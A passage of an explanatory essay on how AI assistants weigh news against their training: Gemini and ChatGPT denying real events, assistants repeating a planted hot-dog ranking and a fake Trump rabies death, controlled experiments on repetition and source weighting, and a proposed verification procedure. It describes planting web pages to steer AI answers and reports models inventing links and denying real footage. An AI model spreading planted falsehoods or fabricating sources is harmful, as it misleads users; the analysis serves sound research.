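So a model can state the correct date while its other associations still belong to an earlier year. Gemini's reasoning looks similar, because it had received the date and still found everything from 2026 strange. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested openly available models, probably much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and choosing a verb tense is very different from judging a news report. There is good evidence for a dated prior in those models, and it is a reasonable conjecture that one caused Gemini's disbelief.

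Google Cloud's prompting guide for Gemini 3 warns of a related problem, which is that the model may rely on its training data instead of the prompt when the prompt contradicts real-world facts. Its example is a prompt that says crabs are fictional. Ignoring that prompt is sensible because the existence of crabs is well established and unlikely to change. The same tendency causes errors when the training data is out of date, for example about who is vice president. The guide suggests telling the model to rely only on the supplied text, which should prevent such errors but would also make the model repeat any falsehood in that text.

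Another proposed cause is training on artificial scenarios. Developers train models partly on invented tasks, in which software simulates a user or a website and then scores the result. A model that has seen many made-up search results might become more likely to treat unfamiliar ones as fake. This is conjecture, but Google could test it by giving the same ordinary questions to copies of the model saved at different stages of training and counting how often each copy calls its search results simulated. If the conjecture is right, the rate should rise with more training on artificial tasks.

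Some users instead blame defences against manipulative text. Attackers hide instructions in web pages to take control of an assistant, often by telling it something false about its situation, and developers train models to resist. That training could make models suspicious of anything strange. This explanation is also conjecture, and it fits the February examples less well. The pages Gemini found were news reports with no sign of instructions to the assistant, and Gemini also doubted the date, which the software had supplied.

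More than one of these causes may have contributed. A dated prior would explain why the results conflicted with Gemini's expectations, but not why the model attributed the conflict to a test or a forgery instead of the obvious explanation, that its own information was out of date. Training on artificial tasks or against manipulation might account for that choice.

### Whether later models still do this

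With search on and the date supplied, assistants handled most news well in early 2026. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants that February, and four scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about the day's events. The researchers attributed 38.8% of all errors to failed retrieval and 8.2% to a model overriding what it had retrieved. Disbelief was therefore less common than failed retrieval. But they had not chosen the questions for being surprising, and disbelief may be more common with news as startling as Maduro's capture.

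Assistants have made both kinds of error since then. In February 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began questioning several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and it counted 39 major errors in five months. In most of them the assistant accepted something false. But Grok also denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, then repeated the claim after Full Fact had published an article identifying the footage.

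Gemini 3.1 Pro also told Full Fact that a fake picture of the Earth behind a moon crater was genuine. A model that rejects real footage and accepts fake pictures needs to get better at telling real from fake. Making it more cautious would probably produce more errors like the one about the fire, and making it less cautious would let through more fakes.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and reported that the Gemini website got the same claims right. OpenAI also said that the test did not reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. These objections are fair as to what most people see, but they matter less to people using other products built on the same models. In an undated forum post titled *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that the model also made up web links that led nowhere.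 The Gemini website gave the same user current, working links. Search in the main app may be hiding the problem without removing it from the model.

Giving an assistant the date and a search tool is not always enough either. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement* is a complaint from a user who gave that newer model the current date, its own cutoff and a list of its tools, and still found it unreliable for research. Asked to review the conversation, the model wrote that it had been reluctant to search and had relied on memory for products newer than its cutoff. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the user could see whether it had searched. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so the complaint is little evidence of how the strongest assistants of late 2026 behave.

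*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports similar errors in models that detect false videos. One model, which judged videos from their content alone, was too sceptical of unusual but real events. It rejected one video partly because it treated 29 February 2024, a leap day, as a nonexistent date. A second model could consult outside evidence, but it treated a lack of evidence as proof that an event had not happened, even though a search may find very little about small local events.

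## Assistants that repeated planted falsehoods: the hot-dog champion and the rabies story

ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture because it had not checked the news. An assistant that does check can make the opposite mistake and repeat a false story it finds. In 2026 people planted two invented stories on the web, one about a hot-dog contest and one about the deaths of the American president and vice president. Assistants with web search repeated both as fact.

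### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted a ranking called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had let him use their names. Lily Ray, a search-ranking consultant, had told him that a single page could change AI tools' answers. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims "as though it was God's own truth".

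Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied the page almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude may have judged the page better, but Gizmodo allows that it may just have been slower to pick the page up. An assistant that never retrieves a false page passes this kind of test without weighing any evidence. A fairer comparison would give every assistant the same page and ask whether the claim is true.

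Nothing on the web contradicted Germain, because hardly anyone had searched for the subject and nobody publishes pages to deny that a contest took place. Background evidence didn't help much either, since reporters might well hold a silly contest and somebody would have to win it. The claim was like the number 79 in Laplace's example, which one ordinary witness can establish.

Germain's ranking was suspect because he had named himself the winner. Laplace's witness became much less credible once he had a stake in the number he reported, and a ranking on the winner's own website is less credible for the same reason. Suppose a reader gives odds of 10 to 1 that such a ranking is honest. An honest list of ten people would put its author first about one time in ten, while someone inventing a list might do so nine times in ten. Seeing the author in first place then lowers the odds to about even.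 The drop should perhaps be smaller, since a real champion would have some reason to write such a page, but a careful reader would still want a second account.

Companies exploit the same weakness to sell things. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product in a category, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first about 44% of the time. Gizmodo lists other examples from his reporting, in which AI tools repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects" and used promotional press releases to recommend hair-transplant clinics and retirement investments.

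### A link is not an attribution

An assistant that links to its source lets the user check the claim, but the assistant is still asserting it. If it says "Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists," that is false even with a link. It could instead say, accurately, "Germain's own website ranks him first, and no other source mentions the contest," which gives the user two reasons to doubt the ranking.

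The second sentence also shows how many sources there are. A confident paragraph looks much the same whether it summarises twenty independent reports or one man's joke, so an assistant needs to say when it has only one source. Otherwise users have to open the links to find out, which Germain says people now rarely do. In Ticong (2026), *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, Ray contrasts the old page of "10 blue links", which left users to do their own research, with AI that "just gives you one answer".

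When Gizmodo later pressed ChatGPT for real information, it replied that the story "mainly stems from a single misleading or humorous source". The first users had needed that disclosure, but it came after Germain had exposed his own hoax in a BBC article, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT could have recognised the problem on the first day.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own ranking, in which she had won a later contest in Paris, but an AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more weight in search by then because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it. The BBC article repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If Germain is right, the system counted a refutation as support, which is another problem with counting pages. An editor looking for a second source would check whether a page confirmed the claim or only mentioned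 it.

### Two deaths and two citations

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed some users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The claim appeared in Search Assist, a feature that writes a short summary above the search results. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), its summaries also falsely included JD Vance's death from rabies and repeated invented details about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary.

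One published screenshot shows the answer below the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes he died. The wording can't fully explain the answer, because *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports that users who asked whether the president was dead got the same one.

Search Assist cited two websites, WKNA49 and ABC News. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026) points out that the ABC News story was genuine, but it was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and never mentioned Trump. The software probably retrieved the story because it matched the words of the query. ABC would have published it whether or not Trump had died, so it was no evidence of his death. Citing it did harm, because anyone who glanced at the links would have thought a major news organisation had confirmed the death.

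Germain describes the same fault in other AI answers, which sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information. Such a citation is worse than none because it gives an unsupported claim the credibility of an outlet that never made it.

WKNA49, which reported Trump's death, only poses as a local news outlet. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) traces the site's story to a Reddit forum whose members invent absurd claims for AI systems to absorb, so the site and the forum were effectively one source. The members have also claimed that blue whales are orange and that a brick will grow into a house if watered.

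The original post was obviously a joke. As Gray quotes it, Vance had been born in 2001 and died "aged 205", and Kennedy had recommended the vice president's bite based on an article he wrote in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes WKNA49's version, in which the crayon article became "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". WKNA49 also credited "sources familiar with the situation", a phrase newspapers use for anonymous officials. Its rewrite removed many of the signs that the story was a joke, and only someone who traced the story back to Reddit would have found them.

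The disguise worked on people too. In its article about DuckDuckGo's mistake, Tom's Guide called WKNA49 "an official news channel".

DuckDuckGo doesn't build the language models it uses. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, lists models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, several of them small and cheap, and argues that DuckDuckGo's answers will be wrong whenever those models are fooled. DuckDuckGo is still partly responsible, because it decides how Search Assist presents its evidence. Its answers "always link directly to one or two sources", according to DuckDuckGo's help pages. That may be enough for the height of a mountain, but a claim that a president has died needs more support. The rabies answer had two links, the most that the product's own standard provides for.

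### When silence counts

The hot-dog claim was hard to refute, but the rabies story should have been rejected immediately. News outlets worldwide would have covered the deaths of a president and a vice president, and Trump had supposedly been dead for eighteen days when journalists were reporting on DuckDuckGo's answer on 25 June.

A lack of news coverage is much weaker evidence against some other claims. The table below starts each claim at even odds and shows how those odds change when a search finds no coverage by established news organisations. The percentages are rough guesses, and the last column assumes that such organisations would never report the claim if it were false.

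| Claim and where the assistant looks | Chance of finding no coverage if the claim is true | Odds that it is true after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Maduro's capture, in training text that ends in 2024 | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| A president's death ten minutes ago, in current news | 80% | 4 to 5 |
| A hot-dog contest among journalists, in current news | 50% | 1 to 2 |
| The deaths of a president and vice president almost three weeks ago, in current news | 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 |

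Silence is therefore strong evidence when the event is important, reporters have had time to cover it, and the assistant has searched where their reports would appear. It is weak evidence about small or very recent events, and about events that people have kept secret, as the Wrights tried to do with their flights. The hot-dog contest falls in between. Most small contests go unreported, but Germain's page also claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists. If that had been true, at least one of them would probably have written about it.

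An assistant can easily miss a lack of news coverage, because a search for Trump's death from rabies returns pages that contain those words and leaves out the thousands of news organisations that have reported no such thing. To notice that they are missing, the assistant has to run a second, more neutral search, such as one for the latest news about Trump. In this case the second search would also have found direct evidence against the story, such as a report of Trump giving a speech after 7 June.

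The assistant also has to exclude social media from the count, because false rumours of a death can spread widely there. During an earlier false rumour, in 2025, the phrase "Trump is dead" appeared at least 5,616 times on four platforms between 28 August and 2 September, according to data cited by PolitiFact. Posts on X that used it received more than two million likes.

The same second search would have helped ChatGPT in January. Maduro's capture and Trump's death from rabies were both startling claims about a president, so an assistant that judged them by how surprising they sounded would probably have treated them alike and got one wrong. A news search on each date would have distinguished them, because established outlets had reported the capture but not the death.

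### The rules that would have stopped each answer

A strict two-source rule would have kept Germain's title out of ChatGPT's answers, but it would also have blocked many true ones. For example, the only source for a café's opening hours is usually the café. The rule would also have excluded Amos Root's eyewitness report of the Wright brothers flying.

Attribution handles these cases better. An assistant could have reported what Root saw and who he was, and that Germain himself was the source of his title. It doesn't need to decide whether an obscure page is true if it accurately reports whose page it is. Attribution isn't enough for medical or financial claims, because a user may act on them, so the assistant should also look for a source that isn't selling anything.

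Attribution would not have fixed the rabies answer. "WKNA49 reports that President Trump has died" is true, but it would have alarmed some readers for no good reason, much as AP's attributed alert about Russian missiles did. Reuters' advice to check further if something sounds wrong fits this case. AP's refusal to treat another outlet's anonymously sourced report as confirmation would also have worked, because WKNA49 relied on unnamed sources and nobody else had the story.

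A rule that only counted sources would have let the answer through, since Search Assist had two. Someone had to open the ABC News story to see that it was about a man in Ohio. This is the easiest check in either case, because it only requires comparing the sentence with the page cited for it, without judging plausibility or reputation.

### What the companies changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. After his article appeared, Gizmodo asked about hot dogs, and Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. It later wrongly credited "a recent study" with exposing the hoax, and linked to neither Germain's page nor his article. ChatGPT offered a ranking of famous technology reporters that it labelled hypothetical.

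These fixes seem to have been narrow. Germain had also published a page about fictional traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. After the BBC article appeared, Kendra Pierre-Louis interviewed him for Scientific American and searched for the subject during the conversation. Google's AI Overview described the feats of a fictional Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

On 15 May 2026 Google clarified in its published spam policies that they cover AI answers as well as ordinary search results. The policies now list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as spam, and Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the update introduced no new rules. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a policy is hard to enforce at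 the source.

Even a perfectly enforced spam policy wouldn't cover someone who sincerely publishes a mistake on the only page about a subject, because the policy applies only to people who try to manipulate search. An assistant that disclosed when it had only one source would protect users from both manipulation and honest mistakes.

There is some sign of progress on commercial rankings. In October Ray found a 38% drop in AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). When an AI answer did use such a list, 83% of the time it left out the company that wrote it. An editor would treat an interested source in roughly the same way, using its information but ignoring its self-praise. However, the figures don't show whether Google's system was discounting self-promotion or choosing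 brands for some other reason.

DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company fixed the result and planned updates, according to the AI Incident Database. Its description is accurate but emphasizes the pranksters, and a system that cites an irrelevant ABC News story will make mistakes without their help. The weakness isn't unique to DuckDuckGo, since its summaries fell between Google's and Bing's at challenging foreign propaganda in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

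Reddit told Gray that it bans accounts and uses language models to detect coordinated fakery, and that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day. The policy it cited prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, which wouldn't obviously cover a joke that a person wrote.

DuckDuckGo (2026) announced in its highlights for the third quarter of 2026 that Search Assist answers would appear more often in five more languages. The highlights include no change to how the feature checks its sources, but they cover only selected updates, and the company may have made one without announcing it. They do include a button in DuckDuckGo's chatbot that sends the same question to a second AI model, though this would help little if both models used WKNA49 as a source.

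## Experiments on how language models weigh evidence against what they already hold

The incidents with ChatGPT, Gemini and DuckDuckGo are hard to interpret because outsiders could not see everything the models had received. In a controlled experiment, researchers write the evidence themselves and change one feature at a time. When a model changes its answer, they can ask, as an editor would, whether it was responding to more independent sources, to better sources, or just to a claim that appeared twice or sounded right.

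Many of the models in studies from 2025 and 2026 respond strongly to repetition and to how well a claim fits what they expect, but less consistently to who made the claim. Some recent models can correctly discount connected reports, at least in an experiment that spelled out the connection.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models passages that agreed or conflicted with what the models had learned in training. They took questions from existing collections where each question has at least two defensible answers, each with a supporting passage. To find out what a model held, they asked it each question in several wordings and kept the question only if the model always gave the same answer and rejected the alternative. The passage supporting the model's answer served as the agreeing passage, and the passage supporting the other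 answer as the plausible contradiction. GPT-4o created the implausible contradiction by rewriting the agreeing passage until it clashed with common sense.

One question is about what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's answer is a boulder, a passage that attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, while one that attributes them to a witch's dance party is an implausible one.

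The researchers then told the models which information to use. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its original answer, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. The questions had four options, so 33.7% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 resisted implausible passages much better than plausible ones, as an editor would hope. But answers were marked correct if they matched the model's original answer, and the plausible contradictions were defensible answers too. The low score shows that the model didn't follow the instruction to ignore the passage, which is a different fault from believing something false.

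GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the opposite instruction, to use only the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model. Google's advice to tell Gemini to rely only on the supplied text may therefore work less well when that text is implausible.

A third task was closer to attribution, because the models read an agreeing passage and a contradicting one and had to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible, and the five smaller models also did better with implausible contradictions. So the models often failed to report a disagreement fully, even when they had been given both sides.

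Sun and colleagues tested repetition, though they did not vary who had written the passages. They added an explanation to some plausible contradictions and repeated others until they were equally long. When the task called for using the passage, repetition helped about as much as the explanation or more. This should worry an editor, because repetition, unlike an explanation, adds nothing to check.

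*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match answers the models already find likely. A test that feeds a model random wrong answers will miss this effect and make the model look safer than it is.

### Over-reaction to a surprising result

A model can also give a surprising observation too much weight. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had people read short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, then judge how strong each athlete was, how hard they had tried and who would win the next match. The researchers put the same questions to Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also built a hybrid system in which the same model turned each story into a small probability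 program, which standard software used to calculate the answers.

The hybrid matched people's judgments better than the language model did alone, especially when other participants had added new details such as an injury or an energy drink. In the cases where the language model differed most from people, Wong and colleagues noticed that it gave too much weight to upsets. A fast runner's single loss to a slower one often cancelled or reversed the model's estimate of who was faster, even though most of the evidence still favoured the fast runner. People adjusted their views more moderately.

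Suppose earlier races put the odds that Ann is faster than Ben at 20:1, and the faster runner wins four races in five. Ben then wins a race. That result is four times as likely if Ben is faster than if Ann is, so the odds that Ann is faster fall to 5:1. Ann is still probably faster, and a model that now picks Ben has given one race more weight than all the earlier ones combined.

When a blogger told ChatGPT about Maduro's capture, it made the opposite mistake and did not change its view at all. Its background evidence came from training, whereas the sports experiment put the athletes' records in the same prompt as the upset. That could explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it. Wong and colleagues call their analysis of surprise tentative because they read examples rather than counting them. They also did not test the reasoning models available at the time, which they expected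 to do better.

The hybrid may have avoided over-reacting because it wrote down its starting assumptions before adding the surprising result. An experiment with coin tosses also suggests writing the evidence down helps. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed nine openly available models 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then added new tosses. Both forms contain the same evidence, so the old tosses should have the weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave the list the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the count the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the old evidence counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models followed the written counts even when these were wrong, so the method depends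 on accurate counting.

### Facts and hearsay

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether attributing information to someone changes its effect on a model's estimates. Each model read a description of an everyday scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true. In separate requests, it estimated the probability again with one extra sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

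Each of the 15 set-ups combined a model with a way of running it. In all of them, stated facts moved the probability in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. The report wording reduced that movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups and made no clear difference in the other two.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026, moved an average of 25.3 points for a stated fact and about 20 for a report. A reader who trusted the unnamed speaker about four times in five, and learned nothing the rest of the time, would also move about 20 points for a report. That much trust seems reasonable for a casual remark about an ordinary scene, but it would be far too much for an anonymous claim that a country has fired missiles at Poland.

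The wording also affected how often models moved in the wrong direction. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 9.2% of the stated facts and 11.7% of the reports, and six other set-ups showed a similar rise. This is unexpected because doubt about the speaker should only make a model move less. The models may sometimes have taken "someone said" as a hint that the claim was false.

GPT-6.1 Sol also discounted reports unevenly. The wording cut its response by about a tenth for information that supported the statement and by a third for information against it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar difference, but OLMo-2, a small open model, showed the reverse. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results, so they need a new test.

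Most of the models in the experiment treated hearsay as weaker than fact, but Jhang had no human estimates for comparison, so the results don't show whether the models discounted it by the right amount. The hearsay was also attributed only to "someone", which gave the models no information for judging the source.

### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to an invented source. The models couldn't have learned the right answer in training, so any consistent preference had to come from the source. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall.

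This ranking is a sensible default for a date of birth, which a civil registry probably has on file, but it would be a poor guide to a government's own conduct in a war. Schuster and colleagues warn that no ranking of sources suits every context.

The models also rarely withheld judgment. When two tables are equally plausible, the correct response is that the question can't be answered yet, and in one version of the experiment the models could choose that option. OLMo-2 7B gave it a probability of 0.2%. When the tables had no named sources, only one of the 13 models, Qwen2.5-32B, gave it a probability above 50% (59.4%).

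A model that trusts government agencies over strangers may still be unable to tell good newspapers from bad ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with 132 real news sites that raters had scored for reliability. A model first answered a numerical question, such as what the ratio of pupils to teachers was in a given country and year. The researchers then told it that one of the sites gave a certain figure, and asked the question again. The figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

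The size of the models' changes had almost no correlation with a site's reliability (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures, but not at favouring reliable sites.

The models rated the sites moderately well but only partly used those ratings in their answers. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering again, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the raters' scores, and the changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. Rating the site first increased the correlation between the changes in their answers and the raters' scores, but only to 0.089.

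This is compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. A username and a civil registry are easy to tell apart by name, but to tell two news sites apart, a model has to know something about each. The models in the table experiment also had to choose between two sources, while those in the news-site experiment could keep their own answer.

### Copies counted as confirmation

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media in three ways. When two users supplied identical tables, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. When the researchers printed a single table and named both users above it, the models still preferred the government. When one user's table appeared twice, the models again switched to social media. They were mostly responding to repeated text rather than to the number of users who supplied it. An instruction to ignore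 simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, studied the same problem in news reports. They first found that at least 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English-language articles were near-copies of an article at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication deals.

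They then gave four models false claims about invented people. Hardly any model accepted such a claim without a report. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted after reading reports from invented outlets.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
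| phi4 (14 billion) | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Two extra copies of a report add no evidence, but they made Llama 3.2 and phi4 far more likely to accept a false claim. The note had no effect on either model. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always accepted a claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded almost the same way to one report as to three copies, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Anyone can produce different wordings by asking a language model to rewrite one story.

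Gemini 2.5 Pro over-corrected when it saw the note. It accepted 64% of the claims after one ordinary report but none after three copies with the note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. The forced choice between true and false may explain these apparent false denials. When Metales and colleagues also let the model answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note.

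Metales and colleagues also tested simple source-counting rules in a simulated stream of news. Half the true claims had only one independent source, and each lie appeared as one original with ten copies. A rule that required three reports accepted all the lies and only a quarter of the true claims. Software that grouped near-copies improved a two-source rule somewhat, but the rule still accepted 57% of the lies and only half of the true claims. The software recognised an edited copy 92% of the time, so it usually missed at least one of the ten, which then counted as a second source. When the copies were reworded, the rule accepted every lie.

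A better approach was to show a model one report from each group and let it judge the claim. Models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. The approach did not help with reworded copies, because the software could not recognise them.

Treating every group of connected reports as one source can also be too strict. Three journalists at the same press conference share a source, but each may mishear it in a different way, so their agreement still adds some evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much. In its experiment, each report is right 65% of the time, and the value of agreement depends on how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. The last column of the table applies the paper's figures to a claim that starts at even odds.

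| Correlation between the reports' errors | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3 independent reports | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues gave four models these reliability figures and six reports from two sources, and sometimes told the models to count only the first report from each source. When the reports had separate errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers were almost exactly right without it and typically about 21 percentage points off with it. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were separate, but more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

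Two strong models of 2026 handled connected sources almost perfectly when nobody interfered, which is encouraging, but the prompt gave them the exact error rates and the degree of dependence. News articles don't come with such figures, and many don't name the wire story they were based on. Shao and colleagues also conclude from earlier work, including *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), that a model may notice a connection and fail to use it.

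### Rumours that no single post established

A claim may have no source and still seem well supported. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models truthful social media posts about six real events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. The researchers had chosen the posts to suggest one of 1,090 rumours, though no single post established it. On average, proprietary models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time and open-weight models 70.3%.

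In the Sydney case, some posts mentioned hostages and another gave a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't say who the 13 people were. It assumed the most natural explanation and then treated that assumption as evidence. The models were also often confident. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half the runs accepted the rumour after reporting confidence of 80% or more.

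Acceptance still stayed above 50% when Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs, and also when they had another model review the five reports alongside the posts. The five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence, like that of Stern's handwriting examiners, who relied on the same forged samples.

These percentages are not rates of false acceptance, because the experiment measured only whether the posts supported a rumour, which could still turn out to be true. The researchers also chose the posts to mislead, so models would presumably do better with an ordinary selection. Still, the result shows that checking each statement separately is not enough, because every statement in this experiment would have passed.

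The same researchers built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim and gives the result to the model. This improved the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The check resembles opening a cited page to see whether it contains the claim. As a strict rule, though, it would reject conclusions that properly depend on combining two facts. The archivists who exposed the Hitler diaries, for example, had to compare the entry about a pardon with the date of Hindenburg's refusal.

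### Surprising claims that are true

Most of these experiments reveal much more about false acceptance than about false denial. *Task Matters* used GPT-4o to make passages deliberately implausible, so a model that dismissed everything strange would have done well when answering from its own knowledge. Schuster and colleagues used only equally plausible claims, and the scenes in Jhang's experiment were ordinary. None of these designs could have detected an error like wrongly denying Maduro's capture.

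Metales and colleagues came closest. Besides the invented people, they used facts the models already knew, and gave the models reports of either a lie about the fact or an update that counted as true in the experiment. The table gives the percentage accepted without a report and after three differently worded reports.

| Model | Lies: no report | Lies: three reports | True updates: no report | True updates: three reports |
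|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 7 | 25 | 5 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 51 | 6 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 31 | 6 | 41 |

Even with three reports, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected most of the true updates. Evidence that made the models accept more true updates also made them accept more lies. However, the reports supporting the lies were as good as those supporting the true updates, so a model had little to go on except how plausible the change was. The figures show how strongly each model resisted updating, but not whether it would have recognised better evidence.

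The news-site experiment also included true figures that contradicted a model's first answer. Across all trials in which the first answer was wrong, the models moved towards the truth 34% of the time, moved away from it 35% of the time and kept their answer in the rest. They used outside figures best on subjects they already knew well, where they needed them least. But few people would find an unfamiliar school statistic surprising in the way the capture of a president is.

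A better test would use matched pairs of news events from after the training cutoff. Each pair would include a true event with independent reports and an equally startling invented event with the same number of copies of a single report. Models should also be able to search or answer that they don't know yet. In these experiments, they had to judge the evidence they were given.

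## A newsroom procedure written for an AI assistant

An assistant in ordinary use has more options than the models in those experiments. It can search, open a page, ask the user where a story came from, or leave the matter unresolved. Newsroom practice suggests an order for doing these things. The six steps proposed below combine the AP and Reuters rules with the lessons of the Poland alert, the Hitler diaries and the assistants' mistakes of 2026. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

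1. Find the specific fact that the claim contradicts. The news of Maduro's capture contradicted "Maduro is in power in Caracas", but no law of nature.
2. Ask whether that fact could have changed since the training cutoff. The software has to supply today's date and the cutoff, because models often misjudge both.
3. If the fact could have changed, search. At least one query should leave the claim out ("latest news Venezuela"), because a query that contains the claim mostly finds pages that repeat it. An assistant without a search tool should hold and give its cutoff.
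4. Open the pages, trace each report to its origin, and count the origins instead of the pages. Ask how each origin could know.
5. Assert, attribute, hold or deny, depending on the odds and on the harm each error would do.
6. When better evidence arrives, begin by admitting that the earlier answer was wrong, then give the new one.

The first step matters because a startling claim can seem to conflict with everything the assistant knows. When ChatGPT argued with the blogger about Maduro, it cited front pages and United Nations sessions it could not see. The only relevant fact it had was who governed Venezuela before its cutoff, and people can replace a government overnight.

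Denial has to meet a standard too. An assistant should deny a claim only if it contradicts a stable fact, if current sources directly refute it, or if a proper search finds no reports of the event and would have found some had it happened.

| Kind of claim | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a well-tested law | A motor that runs for ever without fuel | Deny, and explain why |
| Updates a dated fact, with an official record or independent reports | A new minister takes office | Assert, and give the date |
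| Updates a dated fact, with one origin of uncertain quality | An agency quotes an unnamed official on a resignation | Attribute |
| Very recent, and a search finds nothing | An explosion ten minutes ago | Hold, and suggest looking again |
| Would have wide coverage by now, and a neutral search finds none | A president died three weeks ago | Deny |
| Comes from someone with a stake in it | A company ranks itself first | Attribute, and mention the stake |
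| The user saw it | Smoke in the user's building | Help at once, and attribute it in anything written for others |

### A resignation this morning

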